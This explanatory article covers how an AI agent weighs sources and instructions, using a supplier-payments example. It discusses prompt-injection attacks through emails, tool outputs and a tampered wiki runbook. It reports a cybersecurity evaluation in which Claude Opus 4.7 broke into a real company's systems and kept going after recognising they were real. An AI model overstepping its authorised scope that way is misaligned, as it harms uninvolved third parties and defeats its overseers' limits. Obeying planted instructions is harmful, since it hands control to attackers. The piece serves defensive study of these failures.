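# How information sources shape what an AI agent treats as authoritative

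## What an agent reads, and why no source is neutral

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or database query, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and handle office work such as paying invoices.

An agent knows its surroundings only through what it reads. For a warehouse, that might be a row from a stock table, an email about a late delivery, or a note that another model wrote last week. A person or program chose and formatted each of these texts, and often rewrote it. Those choices affect what the agent treats as true, and therefore what it does.

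### The loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software agent, Codex CLI, works in a loop. The software first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. The prompt contains a list of available tools, general instructions, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user has saved, a few lines about the computer the agent is running on, and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and gives the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives its final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single task.

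A tool return is the output that a tool returns to the model, and the context is all the text the model has available at a given moment. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole of the previous one, so a wrong figure that a tool returned in the third round is still there in the thirtieth. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. This is called compaction, and from then on the agent works from the condensed version of what it read.

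Everything in the context is part of one sequence of text, whoever wrote it. The software attaches a label, or role, to each part. Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have, and lists four for the initial prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. But the labels can't guarantee that the model will follow this order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a programmer can pass a customer's input to a database in a way that prevents the database engine from ever running it as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)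 likewise treats role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

Source labels do leave a trace in a model's internal activity. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests on four open-weight models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off that activity. The probes could tell whether a passage carried a system, user, retrieved-document or memory marker with 97.5 to 100% accuracy, but they may only have detected the marker's own words. A stricter experiment on two models, with 2,160 test items for each, included passages with the same source but a differently worded attribution. Every control fixed in advance counted against the models having a general notion of where text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that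 when label and style disagree, models judge who is speaking mostly by the style. Someone building an agent can reasonably use labels, but shouldn't assume that a correct label produces a correct judgement about whom to trust.

### Sources, channels and two kinds of authority

A source is the person, organization or system that a statement originates from, and a channel is the route by which the statement reaches the agent. One channel often carries many sources, as when an inbox receives messages from banks, suppliers and fraudsters. A single fact about a supplier may also arrive through several channels, such as an email, a database and another model's summary. Trusting a channel is not enough reason to trust a source, because even a well-run mail server can still deliver a forged invoice. To connect a statement with its source, the agent or its operator needs provenance, which is a record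 of where the information came from and what happened to it on the way.

The word "authority" also has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls theoretical and practical. A doctor has theoretical authority, because a diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. Someone with practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. A state's speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a directive rather than an opinion about road safety, so drivers have to keep to it whether or not they agree with it.

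For agents, the corresponding terms are evidential authority, which is how much a source's statement counts as a reason to believe something, and instructing authority, which is whether the source has any right to tell the agent what to do. A bank statement has strong evidential authority but no instructing authority. It can prove that a payment left the account in March, but it cannot authorize another in April. The reverse is just as common. A finance director may have every right to order a payment, but her memory of the payee's account number is weak evidence that the number is correct.

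*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank transfer to show why influence is easy to confuse with authority. A user tells an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, which can't happen without the number, but it shouldn't determine who gets the money. If text in the answer leads the agent to pay Mallory instead, then material that should only have supplied a fact has changed the goal.

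Tools can acquire instructing authority, but somebody who already has it must delegate it to them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a system whose operator requires an assistant to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker. The checker's output then binds the assistant. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision gains nothing by arriving through a tool. (Model developers publish rules of their own on whom a model should obey, and these settle some of the harder cases.)

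### A payments agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The finance team has told the agent to pay approved invoices on time and keep supplier details up to date. An email arrives, apparently from a long-standing supplier's accounts department. The sender says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks the company to update its records before it pays the invoice due on Friday.

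Suppliers do change banks, and fraudsters send emails just like this one. Before doing anything, the agent can consult:

- the supplier record, a row in the company's database with the account number that a clerk typed in when the supplier signed up;
- a policy page on changes to bank details, which a search tool fetches from the company's internal documents and places in the context (an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG);
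- a payments dashboard, which condenses the company's transactions into totals and status labels;
- a sub-agent, meaning a second model that can read several years of correspondence with the supplier and report back in a paragraph;
- its own stored notes from earlier runs, one of which may concern this supplier.

The email has no instructing authority, since its sender is not the agent's employer. Its evidential authority depends on who wrote it. The supplier knows better than anyone where it banks, so a genuine message would be very good evidence. A forged message, whose text may be identical, is evidence only of attempted fraud.

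### Four points at which a channel shapes belief

Each of the five items is the result of a process, and at four points in that process a channel can shape what the agent comes to believe. The agent therefore can't settle the matter by counting how many of the items agree.

Records leave out whatever nobody wrote down. Suppose a supplier telephoned last month to warn that somebody was sending out false invoices in its name, and the clerk who took the call didn't make a note of it. An agent searching the records won't find the warning, and the supplier's record will look the same as that of a supplier that has never had any trouble.

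The search tool then selects which documents the agent reads. The company may have two policy pages, an old one that lets staff accept changes by email and a newer one that requires a call to a number already on file. If the old page matches the agent's search terms better, the tool may return only that page. The agent ends up with the wrong rule even though the company did write everything the agent read.

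Wording and labels can mislead even when the agent receives the right item. The dashboard might show "Verified" beside the new account number. The programmer who wrote the label meant that it has the right number of digits, but a reader who doesn't know this will probably conclude that someone checked who owns the account.

The last step is the model's interpretation of the text. The sub-agent might accurately report that the supplier once mentioned thinking of changing banks, and the agent might then treat the change as confirmed. How the text reaches the model can also affect how the model treats it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that models repeated the same false calculation results in about 40% of cases when they came from a tool call, compared with 2% when the user supplied them. For search results, there was hardly any difference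 between the two routes. The set-ups also differed in whether the model had access to tools, so presentation alone may not explain the whole gap for calculations.

This way of dividing up the process has a forerunner in Trouillot's *Silencing the past* (1995), which examined how power shapes the historical record of events such as the Haitian Revolution. Trouillot identified four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, of archives, of narratives, and of "history in the final instance" (quoted in Overland's *Silencing the past*, 2020). These moments match an agent's channels only loosely, but his observation that a gap in the original source persists in the archive and in every narrative that draws on it applies well to agents.

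An agent's conclusions can also become sources that it reads later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a tool return may support a claim, update the agent's memory, trigger more tool calls or change something in the outside world. If the payments agent misreads the sub-agent's report and saves the note "supplier confirmed new bank", a later run will find that note among its records. The note will look like an established fact, and the hesitant sentence it was based on may no longer be in the context.

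Faults at the four points also differ in how easy they are to detect. A reviewer with the full log can spot a misreading by comparing the model's conclusion with the text it read. The reviewer has to ask whoever built the dashboard to discover that "Verified" refers to a digit count. The unrecorded telephone call leaves no trace in any system the agent can reach, so only the clerk or the supplier can report it.

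No source is neutral, because somebody decided what to write down and what to call it, and the agent usually sees the result without the decision. This is true even of accurate sources, which include most suppliers' records and most policy pages.

### Where the subject came from

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, studied what happens when a document contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with a different name. In one altered passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They counted how often a model gave the original answer (p_o) and how often it gave the substitute (p_s), and defined the memorisation ratio as p_o / (p_o + p_s). The ratio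 rose with model size. The worry then was that models answered from training instead of from the document. Models trained on one dataset gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on another up to 75%.

The other line of research came from computer security. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for placing instructions in material that a model will later retrieve, so that it follows instructions from someone other than its user. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems, and warned that greater autonomy would increase the risk. The weakness is much older than language models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so that whistling into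 a handset could operate the switch. Engineers fixed that in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

The two lines of research met once models began to act. When a model only answers questions, a false document leads to a false answer, which a person may catch. When the payments agent accepts a false account number from an email, money goes to the wrong place, and the email need not contain a hidden command for a security filter to find. Yang and colleagues extend the knowledge-conflict experiments to agents that search the web, delegate reading to a sub-agent and run code. They worry that agents drop answers they would have got right in favour of a false tool return, which is the opposite of the earlier worry. The 2021 experiments used models trained only for question answering, so the two sets of results don't establish a trend, but together they indicate that a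 model can err in either direction.

### The case for deferring to sources

An agent need not distrust everything it reads. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that people depend on the testimony of others for most of what they know, because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. An agent is in a similar position. Its training ended at some past date, and it can't know a supplier's account number without looking it up. Yang and colleagues also accept that tools exist to supply what a model lacks, so adopting a tool's answer doesn't by itself show overreliance.

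Ahad and colleagues offer some evidence of the harm excessive suspicion can do. Some defences score how strongly outside text, compared with the user's request, influenced a proposed action, and treat heavy outside influence as a sign of attack. The researchers built 24 matched cases in which the agent took the same authorised action, and changed only whether one necessary value came from the user or a legitimate tool. When it came from the tool, the score moved towards the range typical of attacks in all 24 cases, and on average it moved further than when the action itself became unauthorised. The size of the effect in deployed products is an open question, because the researchers had to reconstruct the scoring method from its published description and designed the cases for this test. In a separate test, a monitor that reasons about influential text cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%,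 but the agent's success at its ordinary work fell from 60% to 28%.

A payments agent that refused every change of bank details would be safe from this fraud. But if the email was genuine, the agent would send Friday's payment to an account the supplier may have closed, and someone in finance would have to sort it out by hand.

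## Deciding what each source may establish and what it may order

An agent's developers can avoid both blind trust and blanket refusal by deciding beforehand what the agent may accept as evidence from each channel and what it may accept as an order. They can find out things that aren't in the text, such as which clerks can edit the supplier table.

### Five questions about each channel

A source inventory lists every channel that gives the agent text and answers the same five questions about each: who can write to it, what it can be used to establish, what it leaves out, how old its contents may be, and whether it may direct the agent's actions.

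People who write to a channel indirectly count as writers. In the payments example, the sub-agent writes the report, but a fraudster can add to the correspondence it is based on by sending an email. Unless somebody checks the report, it deserves no more trust than the least reliable message it draws on. The agent is also a writer wherever it has permission to save notes or edit a record.

A channel can often establish less than it appears to. The supplier record is excellent evidence of the number a clerk typed in on a certain day, but weaker evidence of where the supplier banks now. Builders have to ask the people who fill a channel what it leaves out, such as telephone calls that nobody logs.

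AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, a guidance page for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends recording when each document entered the agent's document store and flagging any document older than a set limit before the agent reads it. AWS considers stored copies inadequate for prices, inventory and system status, and advises a live lookup instead. A policy page that the software copied this morning may have been out of date for two years, so the record also needs the date on which someone last confirmed the contents. AWS also suggests that when a lookup fails, the agent should carry on from the model's own knowledge and say so. This is reasonable for a general question about how bank transfers work, but an agent that can't look up a supplier's account number should stop.

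Most channels have no authority to give the agent orders. For any that do, the inventory should record the name of the person who granted that authority and how far it extends.

### The inventory for the payments agent

| Channel | Who can write to it | What it can attest | What it leaves out | How old it may be | May it direct action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team's instructions | Finance staff with access to the agent's settings | What the team wants done | Cases nobody foresaw | Current until the team revises them | Yes, within the team's own powers |
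| Email inbox | Anyone who has the address | That a message arrived, and what its sender claims | Proof of who wrote it | The message is new, but its claims may be old | No |
| Supplier record | Clerks, and the agent itself | The account number on file | Changes and warnings that nobody entered | Possibly years since anyone confirmed it | No |
| Policy page | Any employee who can edit internal documents | The company's procedure, if this is the approved version | Exceptions, and newer pages that replace it | Depends on the last review | Yes, but only the approved version, because the finance team told the agent to follow it |
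| Payments dashboard | The program behind it, and the engineers who chose its labels | Totals and past payments at the last refresh | What a label such as "Verified" means | Minutes to a day | No |
| Sub-agent's report | A second model, drawing on letters from outsiders | Where in the correspondence to look | Context and doubts that it dropped | As old as the letters | No |
| Stored notes | Earlier runs of the agent | That an earlier run reached a conclusion | Often the grounds for it | Since the date of the note | No |

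With these answers, the agent treats the email only as a reason to start a check. It reads the approved policy page, finds that a change of bank requires a call to a number already on file, and asks a staff member to make the call. The finance team should also have decided what happens to the payment if nobody can reach the supplier by Friday.

The inventory also reveals a weakness in the agent's original instructions. The finance team told it to keep supplier details up to date, so it can write to the supplier record. If it copies the fraudster's account number from the email into that record, the next run will find the number in one of the channels the company trusts most. The team could remove the agent's permission to edit that field. It could also have the software attach an integrity label to each value, showing how far its origin is trusted. Software outside the model can enforce these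 labels.

### What the model developers have published

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI, the developer who built the application and the user follow in that order, and default guidelines that can give way to context rank last. Tool outputs, file attachments, images, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction in them as information.

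However, someone with authority can delegate it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer passes on a customer's preferences in quotation marks and tells the assistant to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The customer wants every reply to end with a set phrase of thanks, and wants any shipping discount he asks for. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discounts.

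Users can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to obey the project's README and AGENTS.md files, which contain instructions for people and agents. OpenAI wants the model to follow such instructions if they are clearly intended and low-risk, to ignore clearly unrelated ones, and to ask if an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In other cases the model should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed. It should also consider how much the user knows about and controls the text. An AGENTS.md file in the current folder probably deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

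These rules depend partly on formatting. Unquoted text in a user's message has the user's authority, so a developer who pastes a supplier's email directly into that message risks giving the supplier the finance team's authority. OpenAI asks the model to work out where pasted material begins and ends, but strongly advises developers to put it in a marked block or a structured data format.

The wording may have changed since. OpenAI described the same system of authority levels in March 2026, but it revised the Model Spec on August 18. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises, the model's limits and outdated guidance for older models. None of these is about untrusted data, although OpenAI also mentions a few small changes that it doesn't describe.

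Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and any instructions in them count as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take their presence into account when deciding what its principals would want. When one copy of Claude directs others as sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, but whatever they send back is a conversational input, so it should treat any instructions from them as information rather than orders.

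Anthropic says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. OpenAI also wants its model to consider how trustworthy a tool is, and recommends that developers supply the information needed to judge this.

The two companies agree that the model doesn't have to follow instructions in an email or search result merely because it receives them. Neither company's rules can be used to check whether the supplier's new account number is correct. Both also leave a lot to the model's judgement, including which tools count as well established and which instructions a user meant to delegate. A company with a definite answer to either of these last two questions should write it into its agent's instructions, as the payments inventory does for the policy page.

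### Training a model to rank instructions

Publishing a ranking doesn't make a model follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The usual training method goes back to the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each message gets a priority from its role, and the model is trained to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict.

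OpenAI trains its models on tasks of this kind, ranking system messages highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages. For the payments agent, a task might combine a request from the finance team to list this week's invoices with an invoice that contains the words "pay this one immediately". Training would reward listing the invoices without paying any. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, models trained this way follow safety rules in the system message more closely and better resist instructions planted in tool outputs.

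A model could do well on such tasks without learning to tell roles apart. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a planted command. It may perceive that the text came from a tool and disregard any command in it, however the attacker phrases it. Or it may recognise the command as a typical attack because it saw similar ones in training, in which case an unfamiliar wording could get through. They suspect that current defences rely mainly on recognising typical attacks, because human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence often reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

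Their evidence that models rely on style comes from an experiment on the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five role tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag.

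The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% for reasoning with the correct tags and 83% without any tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, those passages still scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text, so the user tags made almost no difference.

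This seems to matter for behaviour too. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that confusion caused the leaks. If an invoice's footer imitates the way the finance team writes requests, the payments agent might treat the footer as a request from the team, even though the software correctly labelled the invoice as a tool result.

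### How well the ranking holds

Several groups have tested whether models obey the ranking, and the results depend heavily on how the test presents the conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models with instructions placed in five positions that an agent might encounter: the operator's message, a configuration file in a code repository, the user's message, a tool result and a saved memory note. Most earlier benchmarks tested only two conflicting sources at a time, but a working agent may face more at once.

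In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, a policy sent first as a system or developer message won less often than the same text sent first as a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6.41 to 48.75% across all 26 model configurations. The hierarchy should produce the opposite result. A company that puts "never change bank details without a call" in the system message to give the rule the most protection might protect it less than if it had used a labelled user message. Still, moving every rule to the user message would be rash, because the experiment doesn't cover closed models such as GPT or Claude, and other models may behave differently.

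Closed models are also sensitive to presentation. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* extends the hierarchy from a few fixed roles to any number of ranks, because agents already work with layered instruction files and messages from other agents. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, then among the leading models, lost more than 8% in performance when the researchers changed only how the prompt formatted the ranks. A builder who tests an agent and later reformats its prompt should therefore run the tests again.

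Such tests also need controls, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction in an email may be respecting the hierarchy or may have failed to read the email. *IH-Benchmark* distinguishes the two by including cases without a conflict, which show whether the model can do the task and whether it refuses harmless requests. A test of the payments agent could likewise pair each fraudulent email with an ordinary one that the agent ought to process. If the agent processes neither, refusing the fraudulent one is not evidence that it ranks sources correctly.

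The ranking is still useful because it gives the model the right default in ordinary cases. For a payment, though, the company also needs a limit that applies even when the model gets the ranking wrong.

### Instruction pages that many people can edit

The policy page is the hardest source in the inventory to classify. The company can't treat it as mere information because the agent is supposed to obey it, but dozens of employees may be able to change it. *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes the same problem with an agent for repairing computer systems at night. When an alarm went off, the agent was to find the relevant runbook (a page of repair steps) on the company's wiki and follow it, which could include deleting and rebuilding parts of the system. The company's security team asked what would happen if someone changed the page.

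The person who set up the agent had agreed to trust the wiki, but as Srivastava points out, agreeing to a source doesn't mean agreeing to every later version of it. If someone added a line ordering the agent to delete and rebuild a system when memory runs low, it would look like any other repair step. A filter for malicious text would not flag it, and a check on the agent's actions would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete systems.

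OpenAI discusses a similar case in which a user tells the assistant to follow a security page on the company wiki that an attacker has altered. The page now says to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The assistant should notice that these instructions contradict normal security practice and ask the user to confirm them. This check works only if the altered instruction looks odd. In the payments example, an attacker could change "call the number on file" to "call the number in the request". The page would still require a call, but the call would go to the fraudster.

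Srivastava proposes treating instruction pages like program code, which normally needs a reviewer's approval before it runs. The agent reads a fixed, approved copy of the page instead of the live one. To detect tampering, the software compares the text's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, with the hash of the approved version. If they differ, the agent can't take any high-risk action. Pages from outside the company may inform the agent but can't trigger high-risk actions until someone has reviewed them and saved an approved copy. The company also logs which version of the page the agent used for each action, so that investigators can trace a bad action to a particular edit.

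Srivastava tested integrity checks on 100 scenarios, in 40 of which someone had altered the instructions to add a harmful action. With no defence, the system caught 2 of the 40; with a content filter, it caught 14. Integrity checks caught 37 but wrongly blocked 4 of the 60 legitimate runs. These figures need caution because Srivastava built the benchmark himself and gives few details. He also writes that the three missed cases changed thresholds and conditions in the runbook. A hash comparison would flag those changes like any other edit, so the checks he tested must have differed somehow from the simple one he publishes.

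An approved copy can still be wrong or out of date. A matching hash proves that the text is the one somebody approved, but the approver may have missed a mistake. If the finance team discovers a new kind of fraud and updates the policy page, an agent with last month's copy will follow the old rule until someone approves the new one. The company therefore needs a named person who can approve urgent changes quickly, and a way to suspend payments in the meantime.

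### A real company taken for part of an exercise

An agent can also infer permission from circumstances when nobody has given any. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how such an inference led one of the company's models to attack a real business. Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.7 on an exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had given the fictional company a name that was also the domain name of an active website.

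Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that it could reach the real company, and mistook that company for the intended target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

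The model wrongly treated several facts as permission. The business shared its name with an invented one by coincidence, and that didn't mean it had agreed to a security test. The model could reach the company's systems because somebody had set up the test network wrongly, so its access didn't show that the owner had consented. Anthropic had instructed the model to attack a target and had set no limits on where it could look, but Anthropic had no right to authorise an attack on a business that had never agreed to one. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of an agent that connects separate facts through a relationship nobody has established.

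The prompt also shows why an inventory needs to list a source's authority to give instructions separately from its authority as evidence. Anthropic was entitled to set the task, and the model was right to take its instructions from the prompt. But the statement about internet access was a factual claim about a network that Irregular ran, and Anthropic was mistaken. The connection to a live outside website was better evidence of internet access than the prompt was.

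A false belief explains only the beginning of the attack. According to Anthropic, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and that this never made it stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the model was pursuing the task it had been given. That describes the early steps fairly, but it is less convincing for what the model did after it recognised a real company.

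A general rule to assume that actions are real might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI's rule is that its models should act as if side effects are real, even when they are probably in a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. But Anthropic's prompt had explicitly described the environment as a simulation. A clear list of permitted targets would have been more useful. Anthropic thinks the model probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

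The payments agent needs the same kind of list. The finance team should list the accounts the agent may pay, and a person should approve any addition. A supplier's name in the sender's address doesn't prove that the supplier sent the message, and if a banking tool accepts the new account number, that shows only that the tool can make the transfer.

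## Measuring how source names sway the agent's choices

An inventory records how far a company wants its agent to trust each source. The model inside the agent also favours some sources because of its training, in ways the company didn't choose. If two documents give different registered addresses for a supplier, and nothing else in the text helps to decide between them, the payments agent may favour the address under a government agency's name. This is a source preference, a tendency to favour a claim or an item because of the source named, with the content held equal. "Preference" here describes a pattern in the model's choices and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

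### The basic test

To detect a source preference, a tester gives the model two equally good items, puts a source name on each and asks the model to choose. The tester then swaps the names and asks again. If the model switches its choice when the names are swapped, the names affected it. The tester must run each version in both orders, because many models favour the first or the second option regardless of content.

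Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put a number on the effect. They showed a model two tables about the same fictional person, company or other entity. The tables agreed on everything except one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to answer a question about that detail by picking A or B. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1. Their measure of source preference is

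SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where C is the prompt without source names, and C′ is the same prompt with one source named for table A and another for table B. A positive result means that the names moved the model towards A. Subtracting P(A | C) removes any leaning towards A that the model had anyway.

In an example with invented numbers, table A lists a woman's birth year as 1986 and table B lists it as 1987. With table A first and no sources named, the model gives 1986 a probability of 60%. When table A is attributed to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the probability rises to 78%, a shift of 18 percentage points. With table B first, the model gives 1986 a probability of 42% without names and 54% with them, a shift of 12 points. The average shift, 15 points, is the model's preference for the registry over the user on this question. The difference between 60% and 42% comes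 purely from the order of the tables. A tester who used one order and skipped the version without names could have mistaken this order effect for trust in the registry.

### Invented sources, and the same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues invented both the sources and the facts, so that a model's knowledge of a particular newspaper couldn't affect the result. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions and attributed them to government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. They put every description in the same table format because a document's format or genre can also sway a model. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all now well over a year old.

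All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both claims had sources, the overall ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private persons and social media users about level in last place. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both of those groups. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The circulation effect disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to a big number.

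Nothing in the tables showed which claim was true. In a separate test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", but most models gave it a low probability, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking of sources as before.

Repetition turned out to be stronger than the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

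- Two different users each had their own copy of the table. All the models now favoured the users' claim, and the average preference moved by about 34 points.
- One user's table appeared twice, word for word. The shift was still about 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence.
- The names of two users stood above a single table. The shift was only about 6 points, and the models kept favouring the government's version.

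The models were therefore responding mostly to the repetition of the text. Two users who agree could be better evidence than one if their reports are independent, but a second user had little effect on the models unless the table itself appeared again.

This matters for email because each reply in a long thread usually quotes the ones before it, so a fraudster's account number may reach the payments agent five times even though one person wrote it once. Software that removes quoted text before the model reads the thread would prevent this repetition.

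Asking the model to do better helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of each source and to ignore simple repetition, and in most cases this did not fully restore the original ranking. They then tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher, and a trainable copy, the student, learned from it by minimising

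L = 0.2 × D(teacher, once ‖ student, once) + 0.8 × D(teacher, once ‖ student, twice)

"Once" and "twice" refer to how many times a table appears in the prompt, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term penalizes the student for changing its answers where nothing is repeated. The second term trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition.

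The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private persons, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt about credibility. When a claim from a government agency competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, a 79.2% reduction. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for government over no source. With social media as the competitor, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The result is promising, but it comes from a single small model answering multiple-choice questions about tables. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in their tests. Real documents are harder because the same claim may appear again in different words.

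### Real names, and what models say about them

When sources have real names, a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models' preferences among news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. The models are older ones, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and their knowledge ends between December 2023 and January 2025. In a typical trial, the model received two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally showed stronger preferences than smaller ones. Where preferences were strong, the models ranked the sources similarly.

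Many of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models recommending seminar readings chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health and medicine, but 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions, such as a physics and mathematics journal that ranked above a specialist translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

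A builder can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. Khan and colleagues compared models' ratings of sources with the choices they made in practice, and found that how closely the two matched varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories. Schuster and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 195 combinations of model and source contrast. Direct questions produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 cases, but reversed a clear preference in 38. To learn how the payments agent treats a source, the company has to observe its choices on realistic tasks.

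Models may also fail to recognise a source that appears under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the organisation's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that uneven recognition could help attackers who invent deceptive names. An agent that fails to recognise a genuine account could also mistake an imitation for it.

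The researchers then tested models on real news stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. They asked models to choose one of three articles. Showing or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. Models that favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets would select a right-leaning article once it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the bias, and sometimes increased it.

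Prompts worked better when they told the model what to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. When asked for fast delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. A builder who wants the agent to give less weight to names may therefore do better to tell it what to look for than to tell it to be unbiased.

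### Matched items in live search

In both of those studies, the researchers chose the items the model compared. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues let agents search the web themselves. They gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. Each agent wrote a search query, received up to ten results and selected the ones that met the request. It saw only a title, a short extract and a web address for each result, and couldn't open the pages.

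This study covers some current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B, and older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. It includes no Claude models, and several of the newer models are small or fast versions, so the results may not apply to the most capable agents.

Real search results differ in quality as well as source, so Song and colleagues paired results from different sources that met exactly the same user requirements. They used a separate model to label which requirements each result met, with the source hidden. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

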